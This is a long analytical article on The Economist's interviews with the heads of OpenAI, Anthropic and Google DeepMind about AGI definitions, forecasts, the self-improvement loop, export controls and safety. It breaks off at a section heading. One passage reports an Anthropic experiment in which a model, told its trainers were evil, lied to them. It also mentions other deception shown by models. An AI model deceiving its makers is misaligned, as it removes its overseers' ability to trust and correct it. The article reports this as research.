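# The Economist's interviews with the heads of AI labs on AGI

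## The interviews: who spoke, when and in what setting

Since January 2024 *The Economist*, a London weekly, has interviewed the heads of three companies that build the most capable AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Much of the discussion was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its plainest sense means AI that matches humans at every kind of mental work. Zanny Minton Beddoes, *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief, conducted most of the interviews. She was previously its economics editor, which shows in how often she returns to jobs, trade and the conduct of governments.

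Altman co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, and was its chief executive when The Economist interviewed him. He also ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, until 2019, according to the speakers' biographies in The Economist's *A conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was Anthropic's chief executive in every interview. Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind, which is now Google's main AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

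On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganisation of Google DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the unit's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. The interviews with Hassabis described below all took place before this change, when he was still answerable for Google's models.

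### AGI and the self-improvement loop

Most AI systems of the 2010s were narrow. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, could only play that board game. A general system would learn and apply knowledge across many kinds of tasks, moving between them as a person does. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, Switzerland, explained the term this way on the Forum's podcast in early 2026. Larsen added that existing models were "jagged", meaning far better than people at some things, such as recalling facts, and oddly poor at others, such as remembering a conversation from five minutes before.

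The meaning of "AGI" varies even within one organisation. Larsen spoke of performance comparable to a human's, while the notes to the same episode describe machines that do nearly everything better than humans. This difference matters a good deal when someone predicts when AGI will arrive, and each lab head sets the threshold differently.

The other recurring idea in the interviews is the self-improvement loop, which Amodei described in January 2026. A company trains a model that is good at programming and AI research, and its staff use that model to build the next one faster. The new model is better at the same work, so the following round is faster still. The speakers use "closing the loop" to mean reaching the point where this cycle runs "without a human in the loop", as Hassabis put it. Some parts of the cycle are hard to speed up. Amodei mentioned chip manufacturing and training time,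 and Hassabis added robotics, where progress has to wait for hardware.

Amodei and Hassabis were debating whether AI could "close the loop" by taking over the making of AI. Minton Beddoes pressed the point because so much else depends on it. If models can build their successors, the first company or country to reach that stage might keep its lead permanently. If they cannot, AI may behave more like earlier technologies, in which followers catch up. In introducing the podcast, Larsen unfortunately gives "closing the loop" another meaning, that of a program which acts, observes the result and adjusts. That describes an AI agent working on almost any task, and such agents already existed in January 2026.

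### From Davos in 2024 to "Inside Tech" in 2026

| Date | Speakers | Setting | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Altman, with Satya Nadella of Microsoft | Davos | Article; 45-minute podcast; full video for subscribers |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Zurich House, Davos; sponsored session | Video and a short description |
| February 2025, probably the 12th | Amodei and Hassabis | Paris, in the week of the AI Action Summit | Unofficial transcript |
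| 20 January 2026 | Amodei and Hassabis | "The Day After AGI", Davos; 30 minutes | Video; several transcripts, one machine-made |
| Spring 2026 | Hassabis | "Inside Tech", a programme of *The Economist* | Video |

*The Economist* had talked to AI founders before. In September 2023, its science podcast, *Babbage*, ran an episode with Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, on how to prepare for the age of AI.

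The Economist interviewed Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at a delicate time for both. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then reinstated him within days, and Nadella had backed him throughout. Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of OpenAI and held an exclusive licence to its technology, and European Union and British competition authorities had begun to look at the relationship. Both men so had reason to show that the partnership was sound. The Economist (2024) found them upbeat and mostly in agreement, and noted how often they remarked on that agreement. The podcast version, *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision*, runs for 45 minutes, but that includes contributions from the host and another editor, so its length is a poor guide to how long Altman spoke.

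A year later Minton Beddoes interviewed Amodei alone, again in Davos but outside the Forum's programme. Economist Impact, the events and research business of the newspaper's parent group, arranged the session, and Zurich Insurance paid for it. The insurer's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists the topics as the state of AI models, American leadership, export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips abroad), energy use and living to 150.

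Amodei and Hassabis first appeared together in Paris in February 2025. The occasion was the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies whose outcome Axios (2025) called inconclusive. The interview probably took place on 12 February, because Minton Beddoes mentioned on stage a "feisty" speech that Vice-President J.D. Vance had given the day before, and Vance addressed the summit on the 11th. The news of that week shaped the questions. Amodei had called the summit's declaration a missed opportunity, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just shown that a follower could catch up with the American leaders faster than many had thought. Minton Beddoes later complained that what people remembered was the seating, with her alone on a huge sofa and the two guests sharing a very small love seat.

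The sequel, "The Day After AGI", took place on Tuesday 20 January as part of the official programme of the Forum's 2026 meeting, and the Forum streamed it live. The World Economic Forum (2026) announced it that morning for 13:30, and Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues (2026), in *Live from Davos 2026*, covered it among the events of the meeting's second day. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) gives the same date and a slot from 12:30 to 13:00, which matches the Forum's time if Digital Watch used GMT. The two men had not shared a stage since Paris. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman did not come to Davos that year.

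Hassabis spoke to the newspaper again in the spring, for "Inside Tech". The notes to *Inside the mind of Demis Hassabis*, an episode of The Economist's *Babbage*, direct listeners to that interview. The episode's guest was the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who had three years of access to Hassabis for a biography, *The Infinity Machine*.

### How far to trust the transcripts

The January 2026 session has the fullest record, but even there the exact wording may be wrong. The Forum made the transcript with speech-recognition software and warns readers to check it against the audio. It contains easily spotted errors, such as "Darren" for "Dario" and "36 sections" for "36 seconds".

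Human editing does less visible damage. Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, published transcripts of both joint appearances with the hesitations and false starts removed. In the Davos transcript, Amodei asks aloud why the industry cannot slow down to Hassabis's pace. In the Forum's version, Minton Beddoes cuts in with "Well, you could just slow down", and Amodei answers her with "no". Gee's version omits the interruption, so Amodei seems to be answering himself and the session's sharpest challenge is lost. Gee's Paris transcript has at least one evident mishearing, "genetic systems" for what must have been "agentic systems", so the video is a better source for any close argument about the Paris wording.

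Summaries are even riskier to rely on. Digital Watch, which follows digital policy, precedes its transcript with a long written report. The report says both men called for limits on chip sales to China, although only Amodei did. It also attributes to Amodei the remark that a slower pace "would be better for the world", which the Forum and Gee both attribute to Hassabis.

Press coverage can also make a forecast sound stronger than it was. According to Fortune, Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. In the session with Hassabis, he said that models "might be" six to 12 months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do, and he stood by a job forecast that covered only entry-level white-collar work. Amodei may have been blunter at another event that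 week. But the transcript is a better starting point for checking his predictions, because different outcomes would prove the two versions wrong.

*The Economist* provides podcast transcripts of the 2024 interview only on request, so most readers have just a short article and the audio. Altman's remarks are therefore the hardest to quote with confidence.

### What an interview can establish

These conversations are most useful as dated public commitments. Minton Beddoes opened the January 2026 session by reading each man's Paris forecast back to him and asking whether he still held it. A chief executive can ignore last year's prediction much more easily in an essay than on a live stream with the interviewer quoting it.

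A joint interview also lets rivals answer each other, and in Davos this narrowed the disagreement. Amodei suggested that he and Hassabis were perhaps saying the same thing about jobs, and that their remaining disagreement was over how fast the loop closes on coding. Readers of two separate interviews might well have concluded that the men disagreed about economics.

In Paris Amodei offered a test of his own forecast. If AI was raising the productivity of AI development by 50%, or doubling it, by the end of 2025, his dates were on track; if the gain was a lot smaller, he would move towards Hassabis's later dates. Eleven months later, when asked whether he stood by the forecast, he talked about engineers at Anthropic who had stopped writing code themselves. That is suggestive, but it is an anecdote from inside his own company, and neither he nor Minton Beddoes brought up the test. She had half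 an hour with two guests to cover timelines, company finances, jobs, public backlash, China and deceptive models. With two minutes left she took one question from the audience, on why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations, and then gave each guest 15 seconds for closing predictions.

An interview also cannot establish what a speaker privately believes, and these speakers had money at stake. Anthropic was raising capital in January 2026 at what Minton Beddoes called an extraordinary valuation. When she asked whether a company without a rich parent company could last, Amodei replied that revenue grows along with the ability of the models. By that reasoning, a forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon is also a forecast of very large sales. The forecast may be sincere, but investors would welcome it. Hassabis used part of his time to say that he had always been confident of returning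 Google to the top of the rankings. Nolan reported that by August the next flagship Gemini model was months late and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Commercial interest does not explain everything the two men said. Both told the Davos audience that they would prefer AGI to arrive more slowly, which is not an obvious way to attract investors. But saying so committed them to little, because neither offered to slow down alone. Hassabis said that a slower pace would require coordination, and Amodei blamed competition from geopolitical adversaries.

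The interviewer is married to Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer and a former Washington bureau chief of *The Economist*, according to the guest biography for *The God Machine*, a Hidden Forces podcast episode about the book. The marriage is no secret, and her questions to Hassabis in Davos do not seem soft, but the connection is relevant when the newspaper's podcast devotes an episode to the book and its subject.

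Altman was interviewed two years before "The Day After AGI", sitting beside his largest backer, and never had to answer Amodei or Hassabis directly. Differences between what he said in 2024 and what they said in 2026 may reflect two years of progress in AI as much as any disagreement.

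## What the lab heads mean by AGI and when they expect it

Altman did not define AGI when he discussed it with Minton Beddoes in January 2024. VentureBeat quoted him saying, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means." He expected its arrival to be "surprisingly continuous", with each year's model a lot better than the one before. He thought the world would panic for two weeks and then people would go back to their lives.

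OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit board was to decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Minton Beddoes suggested to the two men that a board decision could therefore wipe out their commercial terms. Altman replied that the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped OpenAI would keep selling its products. His vagueness about the term may have been sincere, but it was also convenient with Microsoft's representative sitting next to him.

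Amodei was more specific in Paris a year later, saying he meant a model that can do anything a human can do remotely, on tasks lasting from minutes to months, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. He often calls the result a "country of geniuses in a data center", because a company could run many copies at once. This definition excludes physical work. Early in 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that everyone in Washington would know if such a system existed, and that it clearly did not exist yet.

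Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, because the human mind is the only general intelligence anyone knows of. Such a system could, for example, have arrived at general relativity with the information Einstein had, or invent a game as beautiful as Go rather than just beat the champion at it. In Davos in 2026 he said that he also counts robotics, which makes his definition broader than Amodei's. By October he had turned the Einstein example into a proposed experiment, which Kanchwala described in *'It's Soon'*. It would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and test whether it derives the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. The experiment would be hard to run well because current models learn from trillions of words, probably far more than survive from before 1911, and because the people designing the training would know the answer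 they were hoping for.

The Einstein standard is also an odd measure of human-level ability, since almost no humans meet it. Hassabis seems to mean what human minds have shown to be possible rather than what a typical person can do.

### A hard case: famous proofs and ordinary freelance work

The systems of late 2026 are very good at some of this and mediocre at the rest. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers by a rule similar to the determinant's. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, so large cases quickly become infeasible.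 A day later, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

The same month, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic published scores on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents freelance projects somebody once paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

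*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports a smaller test that the research group Epoch AI ran on its own work. Graders marked six recent models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

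By Amodei's definition this is not AGI. The mathematics may be at his Nobel level, but freelance projects are the kind of work people do remotely, and the best agent fell short on nearly six in ten of them. Hassabis's definition rules it out too, even leaving robotics aside. He had said in Davos that solving existing conjectures is easier than coming up with the question, and humans posed the VP versus VNP question decades ago. The matrix result is more of a challenge to his view because most experts had not guessed the answer, although that question was also an old one.

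The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most" valuable work, and 41.3% is less than half of a sample that excludes manual work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless said in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman thought the new model, which scored about 21% on freelance work, might mark AGI's arrival, but he left users to decide.

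Altman's 2024 view, which sets no threshold for AGI, fits the mixed evidence best. Scores on one benchmark rose very fast, from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, but no one could pick out a particular day when AGI arrived. Without a threshold, though, the view is also very hard to prove wrong.

### The forecasts and how they moved

Several of the forecasts below come from outside The Economist's interviews. Kanchwala's report covers Amodei's January 2025 remarks and Hassabis's latest estimate. Hassabis's forecasts from April and June 2026 appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his shortening timeline. Altman's date comes from another Chinese report, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

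| When | Who | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years | 2027–28 |
| February 2025 | Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | 2026–27 |
| February 2025 | Hassabis | 50% chance in five years, "perhaps by the end of the decade" | Even odds by about 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Maybe one to two years, or a little longer | 2027–28, or a little later |
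| January 2026 | Hassabis | Same timeline as before; later in the session, five to ten years | About 2030; then 2031–36 |
| Early 2026 | Amodei | About even odds of one to three years; 90% within ten | 2027–29; by 2036 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years, give or take one | Around 2029–31 |
| August 2026 | Altman | End of 2026 | 2026 |
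| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | 2028–29 |

Hassabis gave two inconsistent forecasts within half an hour in Davos in January 2026. In answer to a direct question, he reaffirmed a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He then said "five to ten years", which would mean 2031 at the earliest. He was talking about how little time society has to prepare, so he probably meant the longer range loosely. The 50% forecast is therefore the better one for judging his record.

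His later estimates are shorter, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". That is partly because time has passed. In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz, when a declaration of AGI in 2025 was still hypothetical, Hassabis had already said AGI was probably three to five years away. Counted from around the start of 2025, that gives 2028 to 2030, which is close to what he says now. But the far end of his range is about two years nearer than it was in the spring of 2026.

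Amodei's dates have slipped by roughly a year, although he presented his answer at Davos as standing by his forecast. He was more open about his uncertainty with Patel, giving a 90% chance of reaching his "country of geniuses" within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and corporate turmoil, and partly about work whose quality is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He called the one-to-three-year figure that people quote a "hunch", at about even odds.

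Altman's position is the hardest to pin down. Fortune (2025) reports that he told a German newspaper that year he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no models could do things humans cannot. That October, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quoted him setting a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, rather than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. He then told *Forbes* that OpenAI had basically built AGI "or very close to it". A few days later, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), he said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs.

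Altman gave his most aggressive forecast in August 2026. On the 26th, TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026). An Altman interview of more than two hours came out the same day, and according to 新智元, he gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. Shortly afterwards, when OpenAI previewed Astra to customers, Altman said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). That is close to Hassabis's criterion. By 6 December, Altman was using the term "singularity" instead. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quoted him as saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a supposed point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders pointed out that this has no agreed threshold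 either.

### Amodei's loop argument

Amodei's short timeline depends on the self-improvement loop. The argument needs several things to be true, and they are not equally secure.

It starts from the premise that models will become good at both coding and AI research. The coding half is well supported. On research, Altman announced in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "AI research intern", according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also said that Astra was the first model it had trained with other models playing a significant role in supervising the training. But an intern works under someone else's direction, and Amodei himself told Patel that AI research includes more than coding and that parts of it were not moving fast.

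The next premise is that these models make a lab faster. Patel doubted this. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. He also asked why the leading companies keep swapping places instead of the one with the best coding model pulling ahead. Amodei said that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity. He said the gain had been too small to matter until recently, so a lasting lead was only beginning to show. That is a reasonable answer to the question about leads, but a weaker one to the study, because people who overestimate their productivity would also say they weren't fooling themselves.

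The gains also have to compound, with each model speeding up work on the next, and the parts of the process that AI cannot speed up must not hold back the rest. Amodei raised this last problem in Davos when he mentioned chips and training time. When speaking with Patel, he named the rule for this problem, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Under this law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

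Suppose, for illustration, that coding and analysis take up 60% of the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes them five times faster. They would then take 12% of the original time. With the other 40% unchanged, the project would take 52% as long as before, so the lab would move about 1.9 times faster. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the remaining 40% would limit the lab to going 2.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

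The argument could still hold. Nearly doubling the pace of AI progress would matter a great deal, and the slow 40% could shrink. A good enough AI researcher might pick better experiments and so need fewer of them, or find ways to train the same model with less computing power. But the sum shows that faster coding alone cannot produce a runaway loop. AI must also shorten the slow steps, and neither man gave evidence in Davos that it was doing so.

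Hassabis's objections are mostly about which parts will stay slow. Coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the output. In chemistry or physics, checking a prediction may require an experiment, which takes time. He also thought one or two ingredients might be missing, above all the ability to form a good question or theory. He said research on continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its training) and world models (internal simulations of how the world behaves) would need to succeed if self-improvement alone was not enough. But in an interview that CMSWire published, he said the only debate in his mind was whether language models are a key component of AGI or the only one.

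He also said in passing that closing the loop in messier domains may require AGI in the first place. If so, the loop cannot be what gets the labs to AGI in those domains. This seems to me his most serious point, or at least the hardest to reconcile with Amodei's argument.

Amodei's answer, given to Patel rather than to Hassabis, is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He said Anthropic already saw substantial carry-over. He also thought continual learning might not be a barrier, because researchers have often named a missing ingredient that more computing power and data then made irrelevant. The evidence on carry-over from late 2026 is mixed. As Hassabis would have predicted, the proofs were on checkable tasks, and Epoch's graders found the models weakest at judging which findings mattered. But the Remote Labor Index covers plenty of work with no automatic check, and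 scores there rose about sixteenfold in little more than a year.

### Two forecasts with deadlines

The deadline for Amodei's Paris test was the end of 2025. The test required a rise of 50% to 100% in total factor productivity, which is a company's output relative to all its inputs combined, so extra output that comes only from hiring more people or buying more chips does not count.

A few weeks after Davos, Amodei told Patel that, by his estimate, coding models provided a total speed-up of "maybe" 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. That fell well short of the test. By the calculation above, a lab would get a 15–20% gain if AI made between a sixth and a fifth of its work five times faster. To double its overall speed, a lab would need AI to do the same for more than three-fifths of its work.

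By his own terms, that should have moved Amodei towards Hassabis's dates. His forecast did lengthen a little, to as much as three years, but he did not give that as the reason. In his defence, the gain had at least tripled in half a year, and at that rate it would have passed 50% around August 2026, some eight months late. But two rough estimates by Amodei about his own company are weak evidence of a trend.

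Amodei's coding forecast of January 2026 has a later deadline. At Davos he gave six to 12 months for "most, maybe all" of software engineering, a window that runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. He was already more cautious with Patel, giving one or two years for end-to-end coding.

He also complained to Patel that people confuse different milestones. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, but he now calls it a very weak criterion. Writing all the lines is a further step, and doing 90% of an engineer's tasks is harder still, because those include setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. Even a model that did all of today's tasks would not necessarily put engineers out of work, since they could manage the models instead.

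In December 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is therefore defensible to say that AI does "most" of a software engineer's work at those companies, which was a bold claim in January, but Epoch's test indicates that it does not do "all" of it, even allowing for the fact that the test's tasks were not mainly programming. Amodei's forecast has about six weeks to run and looks likely to end up partly right, though his "might" and "maybe" will make it difficult to give a clearer verdict.

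### Who gains from a short timeline

Critics say lab heads predict early dates for AGI because such predictions bring in money. Futurism observed in 2025 that Altman's optimism about building AGI suited OpenAI's need for ever more funds and computing power. 新智元 argued more bluntly in August 2026 that Altman had to invoke AGI before OpenAI's planned 2027 stock market listing, because a more valuable and already profitable rival might list first. Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

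The change in how OpenAI uses the term gives the critics some support. In 2024, when declaring AGI could have ended Microsoft's licence, Altman said nobody agreed on what it meant. In September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to a report that Siegler quoted, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He could therefore welcome everyone to the AGI era without legal consequences.

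Patel tested Amodei's sincerity in a different way, by asking why Anthropic was not buying every chip it could if he really expected a country of geniuses within a year or two. Amodei answered that a company must order data centres a year or two ahead, and that one that buys enough for the fastest scenario would go bankrupt if the revenue arrived even a year late. He was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it. His answer is coherent, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell from his spending whether he believes his own dates, because someone who privately expected AGI in 2032 might buy a similar amount.

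The lab heads' financial motive to sound bullish, which critics point to, does not show that their forecasts are wrong. All three men have had such a motive throughout, yet their dates have differed by years, so money cannot fully explain their forecasts. Patel also acknowledged that Amodei had correctly predicted in 2023 that models would become hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. But Patel said he had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work, and it had not.

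## Risk, the race between labs and who should control AI

In Paris in February 2025, Hassabis named two dangers. People with bad intentions could repurpose a general technology for harm, and AGI systems could get out of control or have the wrong values or goals. Amodei shares both worries, and his main example of misuse is a terrorist who gets a model's help with a biological weapon. He also fears that an authoritarian state, particularly China under the Communist Party, might develop very powerful AI first. In the transcripts Gee published, Amodei emphasizes this danger much more than Hassabis does.

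The remedies conflict. A lab can limit misuse by restricting who may use its models, but that does nothing about a model with bad goals of its own. Going slower gives researchers time to work on control, but it also gives an authoritarian rival time to catch up. In Paris, Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such scenarios all the time and slept little because of it. Amodei said almost every decision felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too slowly or too fast could end in disaster, and either way he would feel it was his fault.

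Altman had been calmer in January 2024. He treated safety as a balance of risk and benefit, and noted that experts had usually been wrong about earlier technological revolutions. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would pull the plug if he sensed danger. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'*, he answered that there is no "big magic red button" to blow up the data centre, and that safety depends on many small decisions along the way. That approach is sensible for ordinary products such as drugs, which a company can withdraw if it got the balance wrong, but a company can't withdraw an AI system that has escaped its control.

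### The lying model and the case against doomerism

In Paris, Amodei described two kinds of safety test. One, which Anthropic ran in 2023, examined whether models could supply information for making bioweapons that a person could not find on Google or in a textbook. He said the models were just starting to do this a little and were not yet dangerous. Anthropic repeats the test on each new model and shows the results to national security officials.

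The other was an experiment on loss of control. Anthropic trained a model to be friendly and to have values that favour humanity, then told it that the people who had trained it were secretly evil. The model began lying to them, reasoning, in Amodei's paraphrase, that it was a good AI and these people were evil.

The researchers planted the false belief, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would deceive its makers in normal use. A decent person who discovered that his employer was evil might lie too. The result is worrying because the training had apparently worked. The model had roughly the values Anthropic wanted and still deceived Anthropic, because its honesty towards its makers depended on what it believed about them. Anyone able to change those beliefs might be able to turn a well-meaning model against its owners.

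Amodei did not think this was enough to persuade the world. He wanted evidence "10 times stronger", but said it might not exist, because nobody knows how real the risk is. He hoped research would find nothing to worry about. If there was a danger, he wanted to demonstrate it in the lab. Failing that, he would rather people learned of it from a limited real-world incident than from a much bigger disaster. Minton Beddoes had prompted this by asking whether a catastrophe would have to come first, since countries created the United Nations only after the League of Nations had failed to prevent a second world war.

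In Davos a year later, she raised the deception models had shown in the meantime. Amodei said he had always worried about it but was sceptical of doomerism, which he described as the belief that nothing can be done or that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in four would not be a doomer by this definition. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei himself gave about that figure for the chance of things going "really, really badly".

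Amodei's optimism rests on scientific research such as Anthropic's work on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. He thinks such methods can teach people to control what they build. Hassabis called the technical problem "very tractable" if the best minds had time to collaborate on it. But Amodei said something could go wrong if everyone raced without guardrails, and Hassabis said fragmented, competing projects would make safety much harder. Both agree that companies and countries are racing now, so by their own account the conditions for their optimism aren't met.

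Yann LeCun, who won the Turing award for his work on neural networks, thinks even this much concern is misplaced. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." LeCun has long argued that language models understand too little of the physical world to be a threat, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. His first argument looks weaker after the mathematical proofs of November 2026, although proving theorems is not the same as acting in the world. His second does not depend on how capable models are. But the lying model in Anthropic's experiment had no wish to dominate anyone, so a model without that wish can still be hard to control.

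Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the labs badly understate the danger. They say that training shapes a model's behaviour without letting its makers choose its goals, and that a system much smarter than people would pursue those goals at our expense. They want an international halt. They disagree with Amodei largely about whether humans will get to learn from mistakes. Amodei expects to find and fix faults in today's models before stronger ones arrive, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods that work on weak systems to fail on the first one strong enough to overpower humans, leaving no chance to try again. Laboratory results on current models cannot easily settle this, because the dispute is about whether those results carry over to stronger ones.

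### Whether the labs could slow down

Although both men wanted more time, Amodei explained in Davos why his company would not simply take it. His argument has four steps:

1. More time before AGI would make its arrival safer.
2. American labs cannot take that time alone, because adversaries abroad are building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.
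3. If America stops selling advanced chips to those adversaries, the foreign race stops being the obstacle.
4. That leaves a race between companies, which they can settle among themselves.

Extra time would probably help if the labs spent it on safety. A company that delayed a release but used the months to train a stronger model would gain little.

The claim about foreign rivals is harder to judge. Amodei wished for five to ten years in place of the one or two he expected, so the delay he had in mind was at least three years. A lead of a few months would cover only a small part of that, but rivals are not a reason to refuse a pause shorter than the lead. To enforce a pause, inspectors could in principle find and count the chips and electricity that large training runs need in huge amounts. Counting chips would not be enough on its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*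 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Tenobrus, of the AI evaluation group METR, suggesting that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

The argument depends mostly on how much the chip shortage would slow Chinese labs. Suppose they are level with American labs, and AGI is two years away for anyone working at full speed. For the Americans to take five years without being overtaken, the shortage would have to hold the Chinese to 40% of full speed (two years' work spread over five). For the Americans to take ten years, it would have to hold the Chinese to 20%. If the Chinese start a year behind, those figures rise to 60% and 30%.

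It is not clear that export controls can do this. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and more than three years later Amodei still described the adversaries' pace as similar. In the meantime, DeepSeek had shown how quickly a follower could close a gap. Amodei could reply that the controls had been leaky and that the government was now loosening them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

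Minton Beddoes summarized the administration's case as being that selling chips to China binds the country into American supply chains. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has similarly argued that a ban hands the Chinese market to Huawei, a domestic rival, and pushes China to develop its own chips faster. Amodei said this reasoning might suit telecoms equipment, but for AI he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make some profit.

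The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Most AI chips do civilian work, and a buyer that America refuses may get a worse chip from Huawei. The case for selling depends heavily on how quickly Huawei can improve and when AGI arrives. If Amodei's short timeline is right, chips sold today help to train the systems that he thinks will decide the balance of power, and the benefits of keeping China dependent on American chips arrive too late. If AGI is 15 or 20 years away, holding back Huawei's growth might matter more than causing a temporary chip shortage in China. Someone with Hassabis's timeline could find the case for selling somewhat stronger than Amodei does, though Hassabis did not take a side on chips in Davos.

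Amodei was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out what remained. They may well be able to, but their competitors OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the stage. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can also violate antitrust law. Within six weeks of the Davos session, OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal on the same day that the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms.

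According to the World Economic Forum's record, Minton Beddoes interrupted to say that the labs could just slow down. Amodei answered her point about companies by talking about countries, but a single lab can slow down regardless of what China does. To justify not slowing down, he also needed to argue that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front than with whichever company would replace it. Many people at Anthropic believe this, and it may be true, but every lab can believe it about itself. Amodei and Hassabis could also have promised to slow down if named rivals did the same, but neither did so in Davos. When Hassabis said at the end that a slower pace would be better for the world, Minton Beddoes told them, "But you guys could do something about that."

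### CERN, nuclear inspectors and the real world

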